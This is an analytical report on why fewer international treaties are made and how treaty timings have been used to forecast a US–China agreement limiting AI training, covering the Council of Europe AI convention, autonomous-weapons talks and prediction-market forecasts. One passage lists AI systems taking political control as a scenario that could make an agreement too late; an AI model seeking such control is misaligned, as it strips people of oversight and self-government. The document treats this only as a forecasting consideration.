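Pauwelyn and colleagues think the number of new treaties has fallen partly because treaties already exist on most major subjects, and governments work through the bodies those treaties created. They also describe a backlash against the treaties of the 1990s. In December 2012, for instance, the US Senate rejected the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities, and opponents argued that foreign officials should not shape American law.

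*Multilateralism's Life Cycle* offers a related explanation, that successful institutions change later bargaining. The trade rounds fit this well. After governments had cut most industrial tariffs, they were left with farming and subsidies, which had always been the hardest subjects to agree on.

Kravik thinks writers have exaggerated saturation, because governments keep proposing treaties on subjects that existing law covers badly. He argues from attempts that failed:

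- **Armed conflict.** Most wars are now civil wars, but most of the written law deals with wars between states. In 2011 an international Red Cross conference asked the International Committee of the Red Cross to propose better rules on detention and compliance. Russia, the United States, Iran, Israel, India and Pakistan opposed new binding law. In 2015 governments limited the work to non-binding results, and in December 2018 they could not agree to continue it.
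- **Cyberspace.** In 2012 Russia, China and Iran tried to extend state control over the internet by revising a telecommunications treaty of 1988. Only 89 of about 190 members signed the revision, so two versions of the treaty now coexist.
- **Outer space.** States have concluded no global space treaty since 1979. Russia and China proposed a ban on weapons in space in 2008, which the United States regarded as an attempt to gain a military advantage.

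In each case, powerful governments opposed a new treaty or disagreed about what it should contain. Kravik concludes that the main obstacle is the inability of the traditional great powers to agree on new rules, and that new treaties with real effect will be rare until their rivalry eases. (His exception is the law of the sea.)

An obvious problem with this argument is that governments made 34 to 36 new treaties a decade during the Cold War. Kravik admits that rivalry does not seem stronger now than it was then. He suggests that power has spread to more countries, so the United States and its allies, which used to support many global treaties, can no longer expect to get the terms they want.

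Rivalry is also a poor explanation for some of the missing treaties. Eight of the 18 treaties from the 2000s in the first chapters of the UN list deal with transport, such as agreements on Asian highways and Arab railways. Only two transport treaties date from the 2010s. Quarrels between Washington and Moscow seem unlikely to have stopped governments agreeing on railways in the Middle East. Saturation explains the drop more easily, because a region needs only one agreement on its main lines.

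Kravik's cases support his view for subjects where the great powers' participation is essential. But he gives no comparable list of failures before 2000, and a writer in 1980 could have made one. The chemical weapons talks, for example, looked hopeless for long periods.

Kravik also blames forums that decide only by consensus. The UN's outer space committee works this way, and the General Assembly's legal committee mostly does too. The legal committee last produced a treaty in 2005 and has been working on a general terrorism convention since 2000. Governments disagree about whether the convention should cover armed groups during a war.

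However, the outer space committee produced five treaties by consensus between 1967 and 1979, so the consensus rule alone cannot explain why the committee has produced none since. The rule may have become a greater obstacle as the committee grew from 24 members to more than 100, as Miettinen and Vanberg's model would predict.

Kravik expected another proposal in the legal committee, for a convention on crimes against humanity, to stay blocked. But in December 2024 the General Assembly decided to hold a conference in 2028 and 2029 to negotiate it.

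### The move to informal agreements

Pauwelyn and colleagues' main explanation is that governments increasingly prefer informal agreements. Germany tells its ministries to check, before they negotiate a treaty, whether a non-binding text would achieve the same goal. Canada's policy is that a non-binding text is often preferable for routine or technical matters. In newer fields such as internet standards and financial regulation, officials have mostly worked through informal networks from the start.

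Nobody has a count of informal agreements to compare with the treaty figures, because no depositary collects them. Since 2023 American law has required the government to report its significant non-binding agreements to Congress, but few other countries have such a rule. The closest figure Pauwelyn and colleagues give is for the International Organization for Standardization, whose number of technical standards grew from under 10,000 in 2000 to more than 19,000. This is weak evidence, since national standards bodies, many of them private, write the standards, and governments would not have made treaties on most of the subjects.

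There is better evidence that governments are not just replacing one kind of binding agreement with another. American presidents sent 210 treaties to the Senate in the 1990s and 136 in the 2000s. The number of other binding agreements, which do not need a two-thirds Senate vote, also fell, from 313 in 2006 to 203 in 2012.

An informal agreement avoids the entry lag, which had a median of three years for the nine environmental treaties, but it does not necessarily shorten the talks. The UN General Assembly asked its space committee to treat debris in orbit as a priority in 1993, and the committee adopted non-binding guidelines in 2007. There is no general estimate of how much faster informal agreements are to negotiate.

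Governments sometimes use an informal text as a first step. They agreed a voluntary plan against illegal fishing in 2001, and in 2009 adopted a binding agreement that lets ports turn away suspect boats. The binding agreement entered into force in June 2016, 15 years after the voluntary plan was agreed.

The drawback is that a government can abandon an informal agreement without breaking the law or giving notice, whereas the members that left the Mine Ban Convention had to give notice. Informal agreements also usually avoid a vote in parliament, which makes them easier for a new government to drop. According to Kravik, the debris guidelines are widely thought to be inadequate, mainly because they are not binding.

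Pauwelyn and colleagues reply that officials expect firmer compliance with some informal rules, such as those on finance and medical devices, than with many treaties. Their expectation is plausible for rules that everybody gains from sharing. A company that sells medical devices abroad, for example, wants the same standards in every market. It is less reassuring for limits on weapons or emissions, where a government may gain by breaking the rules while others keep them.

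### The cybercrime convention as a test

Kravik wrote in 2021 that the UN talks on cybercrime were highly unlikely to attract much participation beyond the governments that had voted to start them. Russia had proposed the talks, and the General Assembly approved them in December 2019 by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. Most Western governments preferred an existing European convention and feared that a new one would help repressive states.

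The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime on 24 December 2024, five years after the vote. It opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025 and gained 72 signatories at the ceremony (Help Net Security, *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*). Another 13 states signed between 22 and 25 September 2026, while leaders were in New York for the General Assembly (Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's record, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). By 4 December the convention had 96 signatories (Propp 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). They include Britain, France, Germany, Australia and Canada, but not the United States.

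Kravik was therefore wrong about the negotiation and the signatures, but he may still be right about membership. The convention needs 40 ratifications, and 13 months after it opened for signature it had three, from Qatar in February 2026 and from Azerbaijan and Vietnam in April. The Arms Trade Treaty had 53 less than 16 months after it opened.

At that pace the cybercrime convention would not enter into force until about 2040, but three ratifications are too few for a reliable estimate. Members have to create criminal offences and police powers, which usually requires new laws. Even Russia was still completing its domestic procedures in October, according to the Russian state media report *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (Sputnik Việt Nam, 2026).

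Governments may also be waiting to see what the convention becomes. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that states failed in January to agree on rules of procedure for future meetings of the parties. Russia and China have already proposed a protocol with many more offences, and China's version includes deliberately spreading false information made with AI. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want proof that new offences are needed. Joining the protocol would be optional, but a wary government has little reason to hurry into the convention while its future is in dispute.

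### What a falling rate means for forecasts

A forecaster who relies on the number of treaties made between 1945 and 2000 will expect too many new ones. Suppose states made one treaty of a certain kind per decade in that period, and such treaties arrive at random at a steady rate. If λ is the expected number in the next ten years, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ).

| Assumption about the rate | λ | Chance of at least one in ten years |
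|---|---|---|
| Same as before 2000 | 1 | 63 per cent |
| Fell as in Pauwelyn and colleagues' series (35.6 to 20 a decade) | 0.56 | 43 per cent |
| Fell as in the ten UN chapters (14 to 4 a decade) | 0.29 | 25 per cent |
| Fell as in Kravik's mistaken comparison (34 to 2 a year) | 0.06 | 6 per cent |

The right reduction depends on the treaty. Part of the fall is in treaties on routine subjects such as transport, which is weak evidence about a treaty that many governments urgently want. If the treaty would be useless unless several rival powers joined, Kravik's failed cases are more relevant, and the reduction should probably be larger than the average.

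The older record is a better guide to how long successful talks last than to how likely talks are to succeed. The cybercrime convention took five years from mandate to adoption and the Minamata Convention took less than five, both within the usual range of two to nine years.

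## What agreements on AI have been made so far?

States have concluded one treaty devoted to AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention, and it is not yet in force. Talks on autonomous weapons have lasted more than 12 years without producing a text, and the joint US-Chinese statements on AI are not binding.

| Subject | Starting event | Date | Time to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | First committee on AI | September 2019 | 4 years 8 months |
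| | Negotiating mandate begins | January 2022 | 2 years 4 months |
| Autonomous weapons | First meeting of experts | May 2014 | Unfinished after 12 years 7 months |
| | Formal expert group created | December 2016 | Unfinished after 10 years |

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. In September 2019 it set up a committee to study whether AI needed a legal framework. In December 2021 that committee finished a paper on what a treaty might contain, and the next month a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over with a mandate to draft one. The EU and 11 non-member countries, including the United States, Japan and Israel, joined the talks. Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

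Measured from the 2022 mandate, the convention took less time to negotiate than seven of the nine environmental treaties. The first committee had already done much of the preparation, as the IAEA had before the Chernobyl accident. The convention's duties are also general, which left governments less to disagree about.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI (2024) requires countries that join to make sure that AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them, respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments have to assess the risks of AI systems and give people a way to challenge decisions that harm their rights. They must also consider whether to ban particular uses.

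A main dispute in the talks was whether the convention should cover companies acting on their own account. The United States wanted them left out unless a government chose to include them. Under the compromise, members must deal with the risks these companies create but can choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to the companies directly. The EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine will use "other appropriate measures".

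The convention does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use. It does not limit how powerful a system may be or how much computing power a company may use to train one. A member could therefore meet all its obligations while its companies built steadily more capable models.

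### Why the convention is not yet in force

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, it then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a Council of Europe member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Even if four more signatories, three of them member states, ratified this month, the convention could not take effect before 1 April 2027.

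The treaty needs only five ratifications, but the EU's membership has made the pool of likely members smaller. None of the EU's 27 states has signed separately. A Council of Europe leaflet says that all the G7 countries have signed, but France, Germany and Italy are covered only through the EU. The three ratifications required from Council of Europe member states will therefore probably have to come from the 19 members outside the EU, of which 15 have signed.

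Some of those 15 have to change their laws first. Switzerland's government decided in February 2025 to ratify and gave its officials until the end of 2026 to draft the legislation for public consultation.

Counting from the day each one signed, the signatories have had a combined total of about 37 years in which to ratify, and one has done so. That is a rate of 2.7 per cent a year, less than half the average in Elsig and Milewicz's data, although their figure also includes states that never signed. One ratification is too few to show that the convention is unusually slow, but a low ratification threshold and quick negotiations have not been enough to bring it into force within two years.

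### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have discussed them mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its separate protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus.

Experts met informally in Geneva in May 2014 and again in each of the next two years. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) contains the decision to replace these meetings with a formal expert group open to all members. The group's instructions have changed with each new mandate:

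| Decision | What the experts had to produce |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | Recommendations on options |
| December 2021 | "Possible measures" |
| November 2023 | Elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature" |
| November 2026 | "An instrument", with its legal status left open |

In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General called for a binding treaty by 2026. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution on the subject that led to further consultations in New York. Russia voted against it. The vote showed wide support for new rules, but it could not change a mandate in Geneva.

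The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a transcript published by the United Nations (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the report as heavily watered down. The report went to the CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November.

Most governments at the conference supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. A dozen governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted it within a year. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the EU, so delegates carried on in informal meetings. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to EU diplomats cited in Stanciuc (2026), *‘You cannot hold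 a machine accountable’*.

Løvold followed the changes to the text through the last night. The proposed "framework protocol" became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and its chief delegate was said to have no instructions from Moscow that allowed any negotiations. By half past three both had been removed. The final decision was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and the experts are to report in 2028.

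Løvold, who favours a treaty, treats this as a defeat. The mandate did move forward on paper, since the experts now have to write an instrument and not only list its elements. But the high seas treaty talks suggest that the missing words matter more than this progress. Supporters of a treaty held out for the word "binding" in those talks but gave way in Geneva because, a Brazilian diplomat said, they were afraid of leaving with nothing.

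They could still negotiate outside the CCW, as the supporters of the mine and cluster munition bans did after earlier CCW conferences. The General Assembly could also adopt a text by vote, as it did for the Arms Trade Treaty. Either route would probably produce a treaty without Russia or the United States, and a government may be less willing to give up autonomous weapons than mines if its main rivals keep them.

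### The United States and China

American and Chinese officials have put their names to several texts on AI since 2023:

- **November 2023:** Both countries joined the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the EU recognised that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Two weeks later Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI.
- **March and July 2024:** The General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries to develop the technology. Each country co-sponsored the other's.
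- **May 2024:** Officials held the first government talks on AI, in Geneva, and issued no joint statement.
- **November 2024:** The statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons appeared in each government's own summary of their meeting, not in a signed agreement.

The nuclear point is the most specific of these, but it required little of either government, since neither had been planning to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It also has no means of verification. The 1963 hotline agreement at least obliged Washington and Moscow to install equipment.

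The United States and China have sometimes supported different texts. China has not endorsed the 2023 American political declaration on the military use of AI. In February 2025 it signed the closing statement of the AI summit in Paris, which the United States refused to sign. That July, China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

China's account of the meeting between Trump and Xi in South Korea in October 2025 listed AI among the fields with good prospects for cooperation. AI was on their agenda again in Washington in September 2026, but the dialogue promised in Shenzhen that November was on nuclear risks.

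None of this is a treaty or limits AI development. For forecasting, negotiations on a US–Chinese agreement to set such limits have not started, unless they are counted from the talks of May 2024. Those talks had no mandate to draft a text, so they resemble the years before the first US and Soviet drafts of the NPT more than the formal sessions that opened SALT.

### The White House accord with AI companies

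On 29 September 2026 the White House reached a legally non-binding accord with AI companies. It is not a treaty, because companies are not states. It has no ratification threshold or depositary, and it gives other governments no right to demand that the companies keep their promises. Forecasters should not count it as an international agreement on AI, even if the companies follow it.

Governments have obtained voluntary promises from AI companies, which the companies can easily drop. In July 2023, seven American companies promised the Biden administration that they would, among other things, let outside experts test their systems before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish plans for handling severe risks.

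Voluntary promises can prepare the way for law, as the plan against illegal fishing did. Treaty negotiators could copy testing methods that companies develop under a voluntary accord, as the negotiators of New START copied from START I.

### Draft treaties by researchers

Researchers have drafted agreements far stricter than any that governments have discussed. The fullest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This American organisation expects superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at all mental tasks, to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods. The agreement would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, and leave people free to use existing AI.

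The main limits are on training, which they measure by the total number of calculations:

- Training that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations would be illegal.
- Training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller training runs would be free of controls.

The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times as much. Governments would track AI chip production, and any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building. The agreement would also ban some research, because better algorithms would keep improving AI even under the cap. Inspectors would enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

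The United States and China would lead the agreement and be the first members of its Executive Council, which could later admit others. Scher and colleagues want only a few governments to decide rule changes so that the council can act quickly. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments are also meant to let rules change quickly, but nearly every country takes part in them.

The plan cannot work until both the United States and China have joined. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two stopped together but did not enforce the rules elsewhere, another country would reach the frontier in perhaps a couple of years. Any useful condition for entry into force would therefore have to require both to ratify, whether or not it named them. By the formula used earlier, two named states that each ratified at a rate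 of 10 per cent a year would take an average of 15 years to both ratify. Governments that had written the treaty together could be much quicker, as they were with the partial test ban, but the US Senate could still delay it.

Finke starts from a similar cap but assumes that the members are China and the NATO countries, and focuses on how the agreement should end. He recommends a fixed term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits. Bearce and colleagues' finding on end dates suggests that a fixed term might also shorten the talks. However, developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend the term preparing to expand as soon as it did.

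Members could also leave in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice, compared with six in the Mine Ban Convention. Finke chose four months because that is roughly the shortest time in which a company has built a large AI data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started one. He accepts that four months may be too long if construction gets faster.

Scher and colleagues say that governments do not yet have the political will for their agreement. They offer it as an end goal, along with a version that would start from present conditions and add controls in stages. A text drafted in advance could save time if governments changed their minds, as it did after Chernobyl. But this agreement would require the two leading AI powers to stop their companies' most valuable work and admit each other's inspectors.

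## How have treaty timings been used to forecast an AI treaty?

In 2023, Oliver Guest made the most detailed attempt to forecast an AI agreement from treaty timings, for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Guest estimated that, if negotiations succeeded, the United States and China would sign an agreement on dangerous AI training about four years after both became seriously alarmed about the risks. Guest separately estimated the chance that serious talks would happen, but did not forecast when the two countries would become alarmed.

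Guest had in mind an agreement that would ban companies and governments from carrying out large training runs that seemed likely to produce powerful AI with dangerous aims of its own. Members would check on each other by inspecting data centres and using chips that log their own use, and would try to keep such chips out of non-member countries. Guest thought these terms suited a treaty, but saw at least a 40 per cent chance that the agreement would begin as something less formal.

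### How Guest reached four years

Guest began with the average time that five groups of past agreements took, and gave more weight to the groups that seemed most relevant.

| Group | What the clock measures | Weight | Mean (years) | Weight × mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear arms agreements | Start of formal talks to signature | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| First agreements to cover key categories of nuclear weapons | Start of formal talks to signature | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 |
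| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | Joining the NPT to the agreement's entry into force | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | First written proposal to signature | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | First written proposal to signature | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| Weighted average | | 100% | | 4.54 |

Guest then lowered the 4.5 years to about four, mainly because frightened governments should move faster than those in the historical data. The reduction was small because frightened governments might also wait to learn which safety measures worked, and because Guest counts from the alarm, which includes the time before formal talks open. Guest expected that period to last months.

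The 90 per cent range is two to eight years. Guest imagined a roughly lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows the usual bell curve and long delays are more likely than equally large time savings. A lognormal distribution with those limits has a median of √(2 × 8) = 4 years, and the chance of signature within t years of the alarm is:

P(t) = Φ(ln(t/4) / 0.42)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 0.42 is the spread that puts 5 per cent of cases below two years and 5 per cent above eight. The last column of the next table also includes Guest's separate estimate of a 40 per cent chance of serious talks.

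| Years after the alarm | Chance of signature if talks happen and succeed | Chance including the 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 2% |
| 3 | 25% | 10% |
| 4 | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 83% | 33% |
| 8 | 95% | 38% |

### What the average depends on

The inspection agreements account for 1.88 of the 4.54 years, and they differ from the other groups in two ways. The IAEA has had a standard text for them since the early 1970s, so their 9.4 years mostly reflect how slowly individual countries accepted known terms. (The NPT allows 18 months from the start of talks.) They are also timed to entry into force, whereas the others are timed to signature.

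Without the inspection agreements, the average falls to 3.3 years (2.66 ÷ 0.8). Leaving out any one of the other four groups changes the average less, raising it to between 4.7 and 5.1 years.

The groups also overlap. The great-power security agreements are a subset of the multilateral agreements since 1945, so they count twice. Both groups come from Simonelli's dataset, which therefore supplies half of the total weight. Guest pointed out that the overlap makes the results look less varied than they are, but it hardly changes the average, because all the groups except the inspection agreements have means between 2.9 and 3.9 years.

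The different starting dates could matter more. Simonelli counts any wait between the first proposal and formal talks, but the count for the nuclear talks leaves it out. None of the five counts starts when governments become alarmed. Guest assumes that talks would open within months of the alarm. That happened after Chernobyl, but the SALT I talks opened almost three years after the American proposal.

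### The chance of serious talks

All five groups contain only agreements that governments concluded, so they can be used to estimate how long successful talks last, but not how often talks succeed. With no good data on the success rate, Guest used judgement.

Guest gave a 60 per cent chance that the United States and some allies would agree among themselves on what they wanted from China and, if they did, a 70 per cent chance that serious talks with China would follow. Multiplying these gives 42 per cent, which Guest rounded to 40. Guest was optimistic mainly because the agreement would reduce a danger that both countries would by then take seriously. The reasons for doubt were American uncertainty about whether China would comply, the loss of useful training runs, and possible disputes over inspection.

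The 40 per cent estimate is also based on the assumptions that officials and the public in both countries are already alarmed, and that people worried about AI risk push hard for the agreement. Without those assumptions, the estimate would be lower.

Guest was inconsistent about whether serious talks would end in an agreement. He explained in a footnote that the 40 per cent does not cover this, but assumed in the section on timing that the talks would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe came first. If AI talks failed as often as the economic negotiations in Konken and Lee's study (a third to a half), the chance of an agreement would be 20 to 27 per cent, not 40. Arms talks may fail at a different rate, but that rate is unlikely to be zero.

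### From signature to effect

Guest gave a 70 per cent chance that the agreement would be "completely in force or informally mostly followed" within six months of signature. This is a looser test than entry into force, and the difference matters because the United States might need the Senate's consent to ratify.

By the strict test, 70 per cent is far above the historical rate. Of the seven major US–Soviet and US–Russian agreements, only the SALT I package and the INF Treaty entered into force within six months of signature. SALT II might pass the looser test, since both governments said they would keep to it. Of the eight best-known multilateral weapons treaties, only the Partial Test Ban Treaty entered into force that quickly.

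Guest expected any delay to come from setting up inspections, but assumed that negotiators could work out the details during the talks, and had not checked how long this usually takes. The 9.4 years for nuclear inspection agreements are evidence of how long it takes, so they belong in the estimate for setting up inspections, not in the average for negotiations. Many of the countries in that group probably felt little urgency, so the figure is too high for two rivals who each want to inspect the other. Removing these agreements from the negotiation average makes the forecast date of signature earlier, while using them to estimate the time needed to set up inspections makes inspections start later than Guest assumed.

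### Would there be enough time?

Guest did not estimate whether an agreement could come before AI made it pointless. A follow-up from the Bristol AI Safety Centre put the chance of enough time at 40 per cent or more. Guest's 40 per cent figure is for the chance of serious talks.

The follow-up combined four estimates:

1. **The alarm.** It gave a 44 per cent chance that American officials were already alarmed enough and a slightly higher one for China. If they were not, it gave a 60 per cent chance that the alarm would come by 2026.
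2. **The talks.** It used Guest's four years. The author's own first guess was one to two years, but Guest had done more research.
3. **Putting the agreement into practice.** It allowed six to 12 months before inspections worked properly, or as little as one to three if companies had prepared.
4. **The deadline.** An agreement might come too late if AI no longer depended on large numbers of chips, if AI systems took political control, or if economies came to depend on AI too heavily to restrict it. The follow-up thought this last change was likely, and could come about two years before transformative AI, meaning AI that could raise world economic growth above 20 per cent a year.

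The deadline affects the answer most. The follow-up took its dates from a 2023 review whose median date for transformative AI was 2045. On that basis, an alarm in 2026 would lead to an agreement in 2030 and working inspections by 2031, about 12 years before economies became too dependent. If transformative AI arrived in 2030 instead, the same inspections would start three years too late. The author thought such an early date unlikely. The 40 per cent is an overall judgement, not the product of the four estimates.

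The follow-up therefore does not independently support Guest's figure of four years. It also misreported the 70 per cent as the chance that the agreement would have legal force within six months, when the figure also included the possibility that governments would follow it informally.

### Forecasts on prediction platforms

Metaculus is a forecasting website that combines its members' estimates of the chances of future events. Two of its similar-sounding questions are about different stages of treaty-making. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) is about membership, so both countries would have to ratify. *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* is about signature. A multilateral treaty could count for either question.

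In October 2024 Metaculus gave a 20 per cent chance of membership before 2030, and that December it gave a 35 per cent chance of signature. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* shows that both forecasts had fallen by October 2025.

| Question | Date of forecast | Before 2030 | Before 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries are members | October 2024 | 20% | 30% |
| | July 2025 | 19% | 30% |
| | October 2025 | 16% | 25% |
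| Both countries have signed | December 2024 | 35% | 58% |
| | January 2025 | 35% | 59% |
| | October 2025 | 26% | 40% |

Only 22 people had answered the membership question by October 2025, and 26 the signature question, so a few new forecasts could account for much of the drop.

The gap between the two probabilities is plausible. They imply that if the two countries sign a treaty before 2030, there is about a 60 per cent chance (16 divided by 26) that both will have ratified it by then. For comparison, five of the seven major US–Soviet and US–Russian agreements eventually entered into force.

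The timing is harder to reconcile with the treaty record. The October 2025 forecasts imply about a 7 per cent chance of signature each year until 2030, falling to 4 per cent a year over the following five years. No talks had begun, so if forecasters expected them to take several years, the yearly chance should start low and rise. Perhaps they think AI will either force a quick agreement or make one impossible. They may also have chosen round numbers without working out the yearly rates.

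In June 2026, 144 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 9 per cent chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. That July, 86 forecasters gave a 35 per cent chance that at least three G7 countries would join a new international AI safety organisation by the same date, according to Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*. The higher figure is not surprising, because such an organisation could be formed without China and without limiting anybody's AI.

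Few forecasting questions about an AI treaty have ended. Forecasters gave almost no chance of a treaty before 2025, and there was none. On a question tied to whether the United States would ban TikTok or force its sale, 11 people on Metaculus gave a US–China AI treaty a 1 per cent chance, and were also right. These results are uninformative because anybody who always forecast "no treaty" would have scored at least as well.

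In March 2026, a market on Manifold, where users bet with the site's own currency, gave a 23 per cent chance that an international moratorium on the most advanced AI would be in place by the end of 2033. The market, *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, requires serious means of enforcement, so 23 per cent looks high beside the 9 per cent on Metaculus. But the Manifold market covers five more years, and so little was at stake that one user could have moved the price a long way.

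### What expert surveys add

Recent expert surveys have asked about related events but not about the date of a treaty. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How experts think AI will change the global balance of power*, 43 per cent of respondents thought a binding treaty would concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands. This may help explain why countries without leading AI companies could be wary of a treaty written by the two countries that have them.

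The Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records when a government would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of the United States, Britain or the EU doing so at 25 per cent by 2028 and 50 per cent by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The order did not count as a restriction on release, because the models were already on sale, but it shows that one government can act much faster than two can negotiate.

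The same panel's forecasts bear on Guest's starting point. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and even odds that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035. That makes roughly a 31 per cent chance by 2035. A disaster of this size might produce the alarm that Guest's forecast needs, but nothing guarantees that it would reach officials in both countries. (Guest was about 70 per cent confident that alarm among American officials would spread to Chinese officials within a year.)

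### Reasons to expect a faster agreement

Only the United States and China are essential to an early AI agreement, and trade talks with fewer parties finish sooner. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes that Trump and Xi sign a treaty themselves, after which other countries would follow. The treaty would restrict development only if AI models came too close to being able to cause global threats. A duty that imposes no burden at first is easier to accept, as the ozone and climate conventions showed.

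The US–Soviet and US–Russian arms talks were no quicker than the multilateral ones, and two governments that need each other's consent can each hold out indefinitely. Under a conditional treaty, governments would also argue over the condition instead. Supporters of such a treaty want a network of national AI safety institutes to judge which models are unsafe, so Washington and Beijing would have to accept in advance that foreign officials could halt their companies' work.

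Guest's forecast relied mainly on fear to speed up a treaty. The evidence that fear makes talks start sooner is better than the evidence that it makes them shorter. COVID-19 led to talks unusually quickly but did not shorten them, and the Chernobyl conventions came quickly partly because they required little of states.

An informal deal could save time after signature by avoiding a Senate vote, as the Incidents at Sea agreement did. Some supporters of an AI treaty argue that governments need only share a goal at the start, because negotiators can settle the rules later and update them as the technology changes. The NPT's drafters successfully left the inspection rules for later, but the rules that the Kyoto Protocol's drafters postponed delayed its ratification.

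### Reasons to expect delay

Verification is the strongest reason to expect an AI agreement to take longer than Guest's average. START I was slow partly because its inspection system was new, and nobody has run an international inspection system for AI training. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues could save time on the text, but not on testing whether inspectors can find hidden chips or tell forbidden training from permitted use.

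Guest answers that the agreement would restrict computing power, which is easier to define and count than software. This helps, and it suggests that governments and companies could shorten the talks by developing and testing the monitoring first. Guest regards that as the most valuable preparation.

If McGuire is right about parity, rivalry mainly delays the start of talks. Rivalry can also keep fear of AI from leading to a treaty, because a government that learns how powerful AI could become may conclude that it has to develop it first. Guest also acknowledged this possibility.

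The fall in the number of new treaties, often given as a reason for pessimism, should if anything lower Guest's 40 per cent probability of serious talks, without changing the four-year estimate.

These arguments mostly apply to different kinds of agreement. Few parties, fear and informality would speed up a promise to share warnings or test models, while verification and rivalry would delay a limit on training. A forecast for "an AI agreement" that averages the two will give a date too late for the promise and too early for the limit.

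### How the forecasts compare with events

In September 2026 Washington and Beijing reached something close to the lighter kind of agreement. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. Each government published its own version, and the American one says "super intelligence" where the Chinese one says "AI" because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence".

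The AI dialogue that came out of the Trump-Xi summit was not a step towards limits. Trump intended to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", while Xi said AI should stay under human control (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

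Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends such a dialogue and describes it as "not a negotiation at all". So none of the Metaculus questions on a treaty or on limits has come closer to resolving yes, and formal talks, which Guest timed for the nuclear agreements, have not started.

It is less clear whether the period in Guest's forecast has begun, because the alarm that starts it has no agreed date. There are signs of alarm in the United States. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in a 2026 newsletter that about 1,337 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. But the forecast depends on alarm that makes extreme measures possible, and Trump's remarks at the summit suggest that the American government has not reached that point. The lack of an agreed date also makes the forecast hard to score, because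 if no treaty appears, a defender can always say that the alarm has not yet come.

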